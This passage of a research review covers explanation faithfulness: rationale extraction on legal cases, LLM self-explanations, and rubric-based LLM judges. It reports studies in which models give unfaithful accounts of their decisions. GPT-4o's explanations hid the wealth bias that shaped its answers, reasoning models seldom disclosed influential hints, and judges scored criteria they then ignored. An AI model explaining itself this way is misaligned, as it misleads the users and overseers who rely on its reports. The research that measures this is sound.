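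Researchers compared MaRC, which optimises a mask for each text, with ISR, which scores words in seven ways, including LIME, attention weights and random numbers. For each case, ISR picks the scoring method and passage length that give the passage whose removal changes the output most. They adapted ISR to return several continuous passages, because a single passage rarely justifies a legal decision.

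The table compares them with three of the scoring methods, each used on its own. The first two rows show adjusted versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use a blank text as the reference point. Higher scores are better for both.

| Measure | MaRC | ISR | LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
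| F1 from the rationale alone (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| F1 without the rationale (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Even for highlights alone, the ranking of the methods depends on the metric. MaRC does best in the first two rows, attention in the third and LIME in the fourth. If MaRC's rationales always led to the original predictions, their F1 score would be 0.77 instead of 0.58. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the classifier, attention did best and ISR beat MaRC.

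For the human evaluation, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported the court's finding of a violation. A second expert saw only the passages chosen by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether each set as a whole supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

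The second expert objected mainly that the passages made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and others were stray dates or paragraph numbers. Some stopped just before the important fact. For one eviction case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, ISR produced 25 fragments that the expert dismissed as "just random words". The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which told the story of the case in order.

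### Missing aspects or poor selection?

These complaints are mainly about poor selection. MaRC highlighted more text than the first expert (5,183 tokens compared with 3,959) but split it into 168 pieces instead of 91, so allowing longer rationales would not have been enough to solve the problem. The expert often wanted more information, including the subject of a sentence or the words next to a highlight. Readers cannot tell from fragments like these whether the extractor found every legally important consideration.

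An earlier round supports the same conclusion. A panel of experts judged passages from five other cases one at a time and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The researchers dropped this part of the evaluation because single passages conveyed so little.

The format of the main evaluation made the fragments look worse than they would in practice, where a lawyer would see highlights inside the full document and could read the rest of the sentence. Complete paragraphs chosen by a person lose much less without the surrounding text. The sample is also small, with ten cases and one judge. The researchers tried language models as additional judges, but the best agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71).

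The highlights may have been faithful despite the expert's verdict. A classifier that is wrong in almost a quarter of cases may really rely on dates, paragraph numbers and stock phrases. If so, highlighting those fragments would be accurate, and the expert's objection would apply to the classifier's reasons, not the highlights. MaRC's high sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are consistent with this, but its low F1 score makes it hard to be confident.

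### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared single rationales, several rationales, attribution scores and concepts on one classifier that weighs several aspects. CEBaB and LIBERTy contain suitable decisions but have not been used to compare highlights. The 2026 replication of ConSim covers attributions and concepts, but not highlights, and its datasets have no aspect labels. The human rights study has no concept-based method. Antognini and Faltings compared one excerpt with several on beer reviews, but mostly by their overlap with human annotations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attributions put into words with reasons that a model writes itself, but for question answering.

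CEBaB could support such a comparison. Readers would study an explanation of the classifier's rating for one review, then predict the classifier's ratings for rewritten versions of that review. Additional rewrites would have to change two aspects at once, to test whether readers had understood how the classifier combines them.

The artificial beer classifier shows what this kind of test could measure. Its four phrases can be present or absent in 16 combinations, half of which get a positive label. Suppose a reader sees an explanation for the copper-coloured beer, which contains all four phrases, and uses it to predict the label for every combination. The result depends on how the reader interprets the explanation:

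| Explanation | Reader's interpretation | Correct labels out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight of the taste | positive if this phrase is present | 14 |
| Highlight of the colour and smell | positive if both are present | 10 |
| Highlight of all three compliments | positive if all three are present | 10 |
| Highlight of all three compliments | positive if any two are present | 14 |
| Highlight of all three compliments | positive if any one is present | 10 |
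| Shapley values for the label | positive if they add up to at least 1/2 | 14 |
| Signed weights and the threshold | positive if the sum reaches the threshold | 16 |

The first two highlights have identical sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, but one leads to four more correct predictions than the other. Highlighting all three compliments includes more of the evidence but helps only a reader who guesses a suitable rule. An ideal ConRAT, an ideal concept bottleneck, and Shapley values for the score, presented with the threshold, could each give the explanation in the last row, so these three would tie.

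The taste highlight looks almost as good as the full rule, with 14 correct labels out of 16. It mislabels two reviews, one that praises the taste but faults the palate and one that praises only the colour and smell. In both, the other aspects change the label that the taste alone would give. A test of mostly one-sided reviews would rarely include such cases, so a fair comparison needs plenty of mixed reviews.

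## Does the answer change when a large language model makes the decision?

Someone can now paste a beer review into a large language model and ask it to classify the review, quote its evidence, score each aspect and explain how it weighed them. For the copper-coloured beer, a model might quote all four phrases, assign them to appearance, aroma, taste and palate, and write that the taste counted double and outweighed the thin palate. If it also states its threshold, its answer contains everything a complete explanation should.

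But the answer may not be faithful, because nothing guarantees that the quoted phrases or the stated weights produced the verdict. A model that ignores the palate could write the same explanation. The snippets in the Text Bottleneck Model have the same problem.

### Highlights that a model reports for itself

A deletion test also works on these highlights. If the words a model highlights mattered to its verdict, deleting them should make it less likely to reach the same one.

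*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applied self-consistency checks to three kinds of explanation: important words, redacted texts, and texts rewritten to get a different verdict. Faithfulness varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general. Even a model that passes such a check may have left something out of its explanation. For example, a highlight of only the taste of the copper-coloured beer passes the deletion test.

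Training might make a large language model's explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes explanations constructed for training two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On 1,000 texts from a sentiment dataset, the constructed explanations were more faithful than the models' own.

Other researchers have compared models' highlights with human annotations, which measures plausibility. Liu and colleagues tested llama-3.1-8b-instruct against their small extractor in an appendix to *Breaking Free from MMI*. In one test they included two reviews with the right words marked in the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the model on the class labels. The appendix to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, by Liu and colleagues, repeats these Llama results and adds two datasets. The table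 shows F1 scores out of 100. The extractor was trained on vector length, except for palate and location, where it is the 2016 model trained with an attacker.

| Dataset | Small extractor | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
| Beer aroma | 68.7 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Beer palate | 62.0 | 50.4 | 16.4 |
| Hotel location | 51.7 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
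| Hotel service | 48.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

Given two examples, Llama did about as well on beer as random selection. Only 15.4 percent of the words it selected for appearance were correct, while random selection would be right about 18.5 percent of the time, since annotators had marked that share of all words. One printed response suggests that Llama did poorly because it was explaining a different verdict from the one requested. Asked about a beer's appearance, it quoted praise of the balance, the aftertaste and the beer overall, and left out the sentence about colour and foam.

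Fine-tuning largely fixed this for beer, but the model still found less than half of the annotated words about appearance. It also often failed to classify the text. In 53 percent of its responses about hotel cleanliness, it gave no clear label, so there was no classification for the highlighted text to explain.

The comparison is also dated. Meta released this model in July 2024, and it was small even then, so its scores are weak evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 would highlight.

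### Explanations in words

A model can also explain its decision in sentences. These can name aspects and weights, but they may omit words that influenced the prediction. To address this, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) proposes G-TEx, which uses a highlighting method to find the important words and gives them to the model as cues for its written explanation.

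Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether the concepts that a model cites are the ones that affect its answers. As in CEBaB, they changed one concept at a time and measured the effect:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into categories.
2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove the concept or change its value, leaving the rest alone.
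3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers measure the concept's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change. This number is 0 if the model chooses each answer equally often in both versions, and it grows as the two sets of answers move apart.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and counts how often they present the concept as an influence.
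6. Faithfulness is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the two match perfectly and negative if the model tends to cite the concepts that matter least.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of an effect. The researchers therefore fit a statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size.

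They first used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. The model has to answer who is "generally incompetent". The table shows each concept's effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
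|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model never cited it. It always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect. It almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

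Across all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4o, for example, runs from 0.24 to 0.86. GPT-3.5's failures were more worrying because its explanations more often hid social bias.

On 30 medical exam questions, which usually require weighing several findings, the scores were lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude's answers, but Claude never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

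All three models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models that reason at length before answering may have the same problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

This test can penalise a complete explanation. Suppose a model follows the artificial beer rule almost without error. In the copper-coloured review, changing one phrase at a time has a large effect only when the phrase is about taste. A model that always cites only the taste therefore gets a perfect 1. A model that always cites all four aspects gets no score, because a correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never varies. The effects also have no sign, so the test cannot check whether the model presents the thin palate as a point for or against the beer. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts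 at once in future work, which would also help test claims about how aspects combine.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) looks inside the model for the concepts that its explanation cites. In one example, a model explains its classification of a contract clause with three concepts, of which two are important for the prediction, so the explanation scores 0.67. This kind of score is lowered by false claims but not by omissions, so a model that truthfully cited only the taste would score 1.

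### Two ways to reach a verdict from a rubric

A developer can give the model a rubric, which is a list of criteria to judge, instead of asking for a free-form explanation. Researchers often use rubrics to train other language models, with the overall grade as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to get that grade. In explicit aggregation, the model judges each criterion and a program combines the results by a fixed formula. In implicit aggregation, the model receives all the criteria and gives a single overall grade.

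The usual formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) states it, is

grade = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the text meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. The program sets results below 0 to 0. With the weights from the artificial beer classifier, the copper-coloured beer gets (1 + 1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and a pass mark of 0.5 reproduces the classifier's rule exactly.

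In effect, this is a concept bottleneck model built by prompting, and anyone can recalculate or correct its verdict in the same way. The formula also shows which criteria can make up for others. A beer with a good colour and smell but no praise for its taste gets 2/4 and still passes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this as a weakness, because a model in training can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A developer who wants to prevent this can require that several criteria all be met, and that requirement is equally visible.

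If the model gives the verdict separately from the criterion scores, no formula links the two, just as in essay scoring by trait.

One advantage of a separate verdict is that the weights can adapt to the text. When a hotel guest writes that the location mattered much more than the noise, a fixed formula still uses the same weights. As a compromise, the model could state its weights for each review and a program could calculate the weighted sum. Readers could then see how the aspects were combined, but perhaps not why the model chose those weights.

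A simple formula can be at least as accurate as a complicated one. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes a test that kept the judgments on each criterion fixed and changed only how a program combined them. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved accuracy. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA as the judge, the simple formula was the most accurate. The test did not include verdicts that the model gave separately.

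### Whether the scores account for a separate verdict

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely a judge model's overall verdicts follow its scores on individual criteria. For each of the 500 difficult user requests in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave a separate overall verdict. The researchers used regression to predict the verdict from the five scores, first with a weighted sum and then with added squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the better fit left unexplained.

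| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For most of these judges, someone who saw only the five scores would often have predicted the wrong verdict. The judges also scored conciseness but, according to Feuer and colleagues, ignored it when reaching their verdicts. A reader of the scores would assume it had counted.

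*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in attributing the unexplained part to factors outside the rubric, because the judge was prompted to adapt its weights to each request. Suppose a judge scores two unrelated criteria as good or bad, then bases its verdict entirely on the first for half of the requests and entirely on the second for the rest. Every verdict follows from the scores, but the regression explains only half of the variation. Unreadable responses, which Feuer and colleagues counted as ties, may also have added noise. They made up 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's responses in the runs without reasoning.

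Averaging can hide how badly a rubric explains individual verdicts. When the researchers converted the verdicts into an overall ranking of the competing models, a weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variation.

These judges are old, but some newer ones also reduce a rubric to one criterion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares 26 language models as graders of Thai bar exam essays, where both the final answer and the legal reasoning should count. One weak judge, which the paper calls Mini, gave high grades whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another, Nano, gave the same grade whenever the reasoning left out the decisive citation, whether or not the answer was correct.

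### Halo effects

Scores on different criteria are also not always separate judgments. Human graders who like an essay tend to score it well on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of their criteria. When scores are that closely correlated, the verdict may be easy to predict from them, but nobody can tell which criterion produced it.

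High correlations alone do not prove a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, then measured the correlation that remained between the criteria. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. It was 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6.

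People may be no better than language models. Both scored two sets of English essays for the same traits. On the first set, the models' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two trained human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because an earlier comparison on different essays had the opposite result.

Asking about each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 for six cheaper models. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, makes separate calls by default. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses them in its main tests and in further runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

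Separate calls keep one written score from influencing the next, but each call still includes the whole text. Praise for a beer's taste may cause the judge to miss a complaint about its palate, even when the question is only about palate. The correct grade for a review that praises the taste and faults the palate is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, which fails. If the judge misses the complaint, the program calculates 2/4 = 0.5 and the beer passes. The arithmetic is correct and visible, but the palate score is wrong. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when information leaks from one concept into another.

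Huang, Wang and Hsieh (*Inside the Scorer*, 2026) looked for separate representations of scoring criteria in 25 small open-weight models as they scored English essays by Taiwanese students. They had Llama 3.3 worsen good essays on one criterion at a time, such as grammar. They then compared each model's activations for the good and worsened versions to get a direction for each criterion, like a concept activation vector. In the two longer writing tasks, the directions clearly differed between criteria.

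The researchers then pushed the activations along these directions to see how the score changed. If a model used grammar and vocabulary separately, pushing along the grammar direction should have worked better on an essay with worsened grammar than pushing along another criterion's direction. It worked only about 2 percent better, and none of the ten comparisons they could test showed a detectable difference. A model can therefore represent several criteria without using them as separate inputs to its score. These models had at most 10 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so larger chat models may behave differently.

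### What a visible formula leaves open

A fixed formula shows how the scores combine, but its stated weights can still mislead. Some systems score each criterion with the judge's probability that the text meets it, instead of 0 or 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can then contribute unequally. Suppose praise of the colour raises the colour score from 0.1 to 0.9, while praise of the smell raises the smell score only from 0.4 to 0.6. The colour then counts four times as much as the smell, although the formula gives them equal weights.

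The scores can also depend on how the developer numbers the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbers in a rubric while keeping the description of each level. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grades once the scores are converted back, apart from random variation. The reversal affected every judge tested to some degree.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In Sunkavalli's study, each essay's total is the sum of its five competency scores, with a maximum of 1,000. On the same essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays would have passed by the human scores but failed by those of Amazon's Nova Lite. The formula is the same for every judge, so it cannot explain why one judge passes an essay and another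 fails it.

Judges agree much more when the rubric specifies exactly what earns each point. In the exam-grading experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores with the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Most of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer, and a beer review has no official answer. A developer can define what counts as praise of the taste, but how much weight that praise should get is a matter of opinion.
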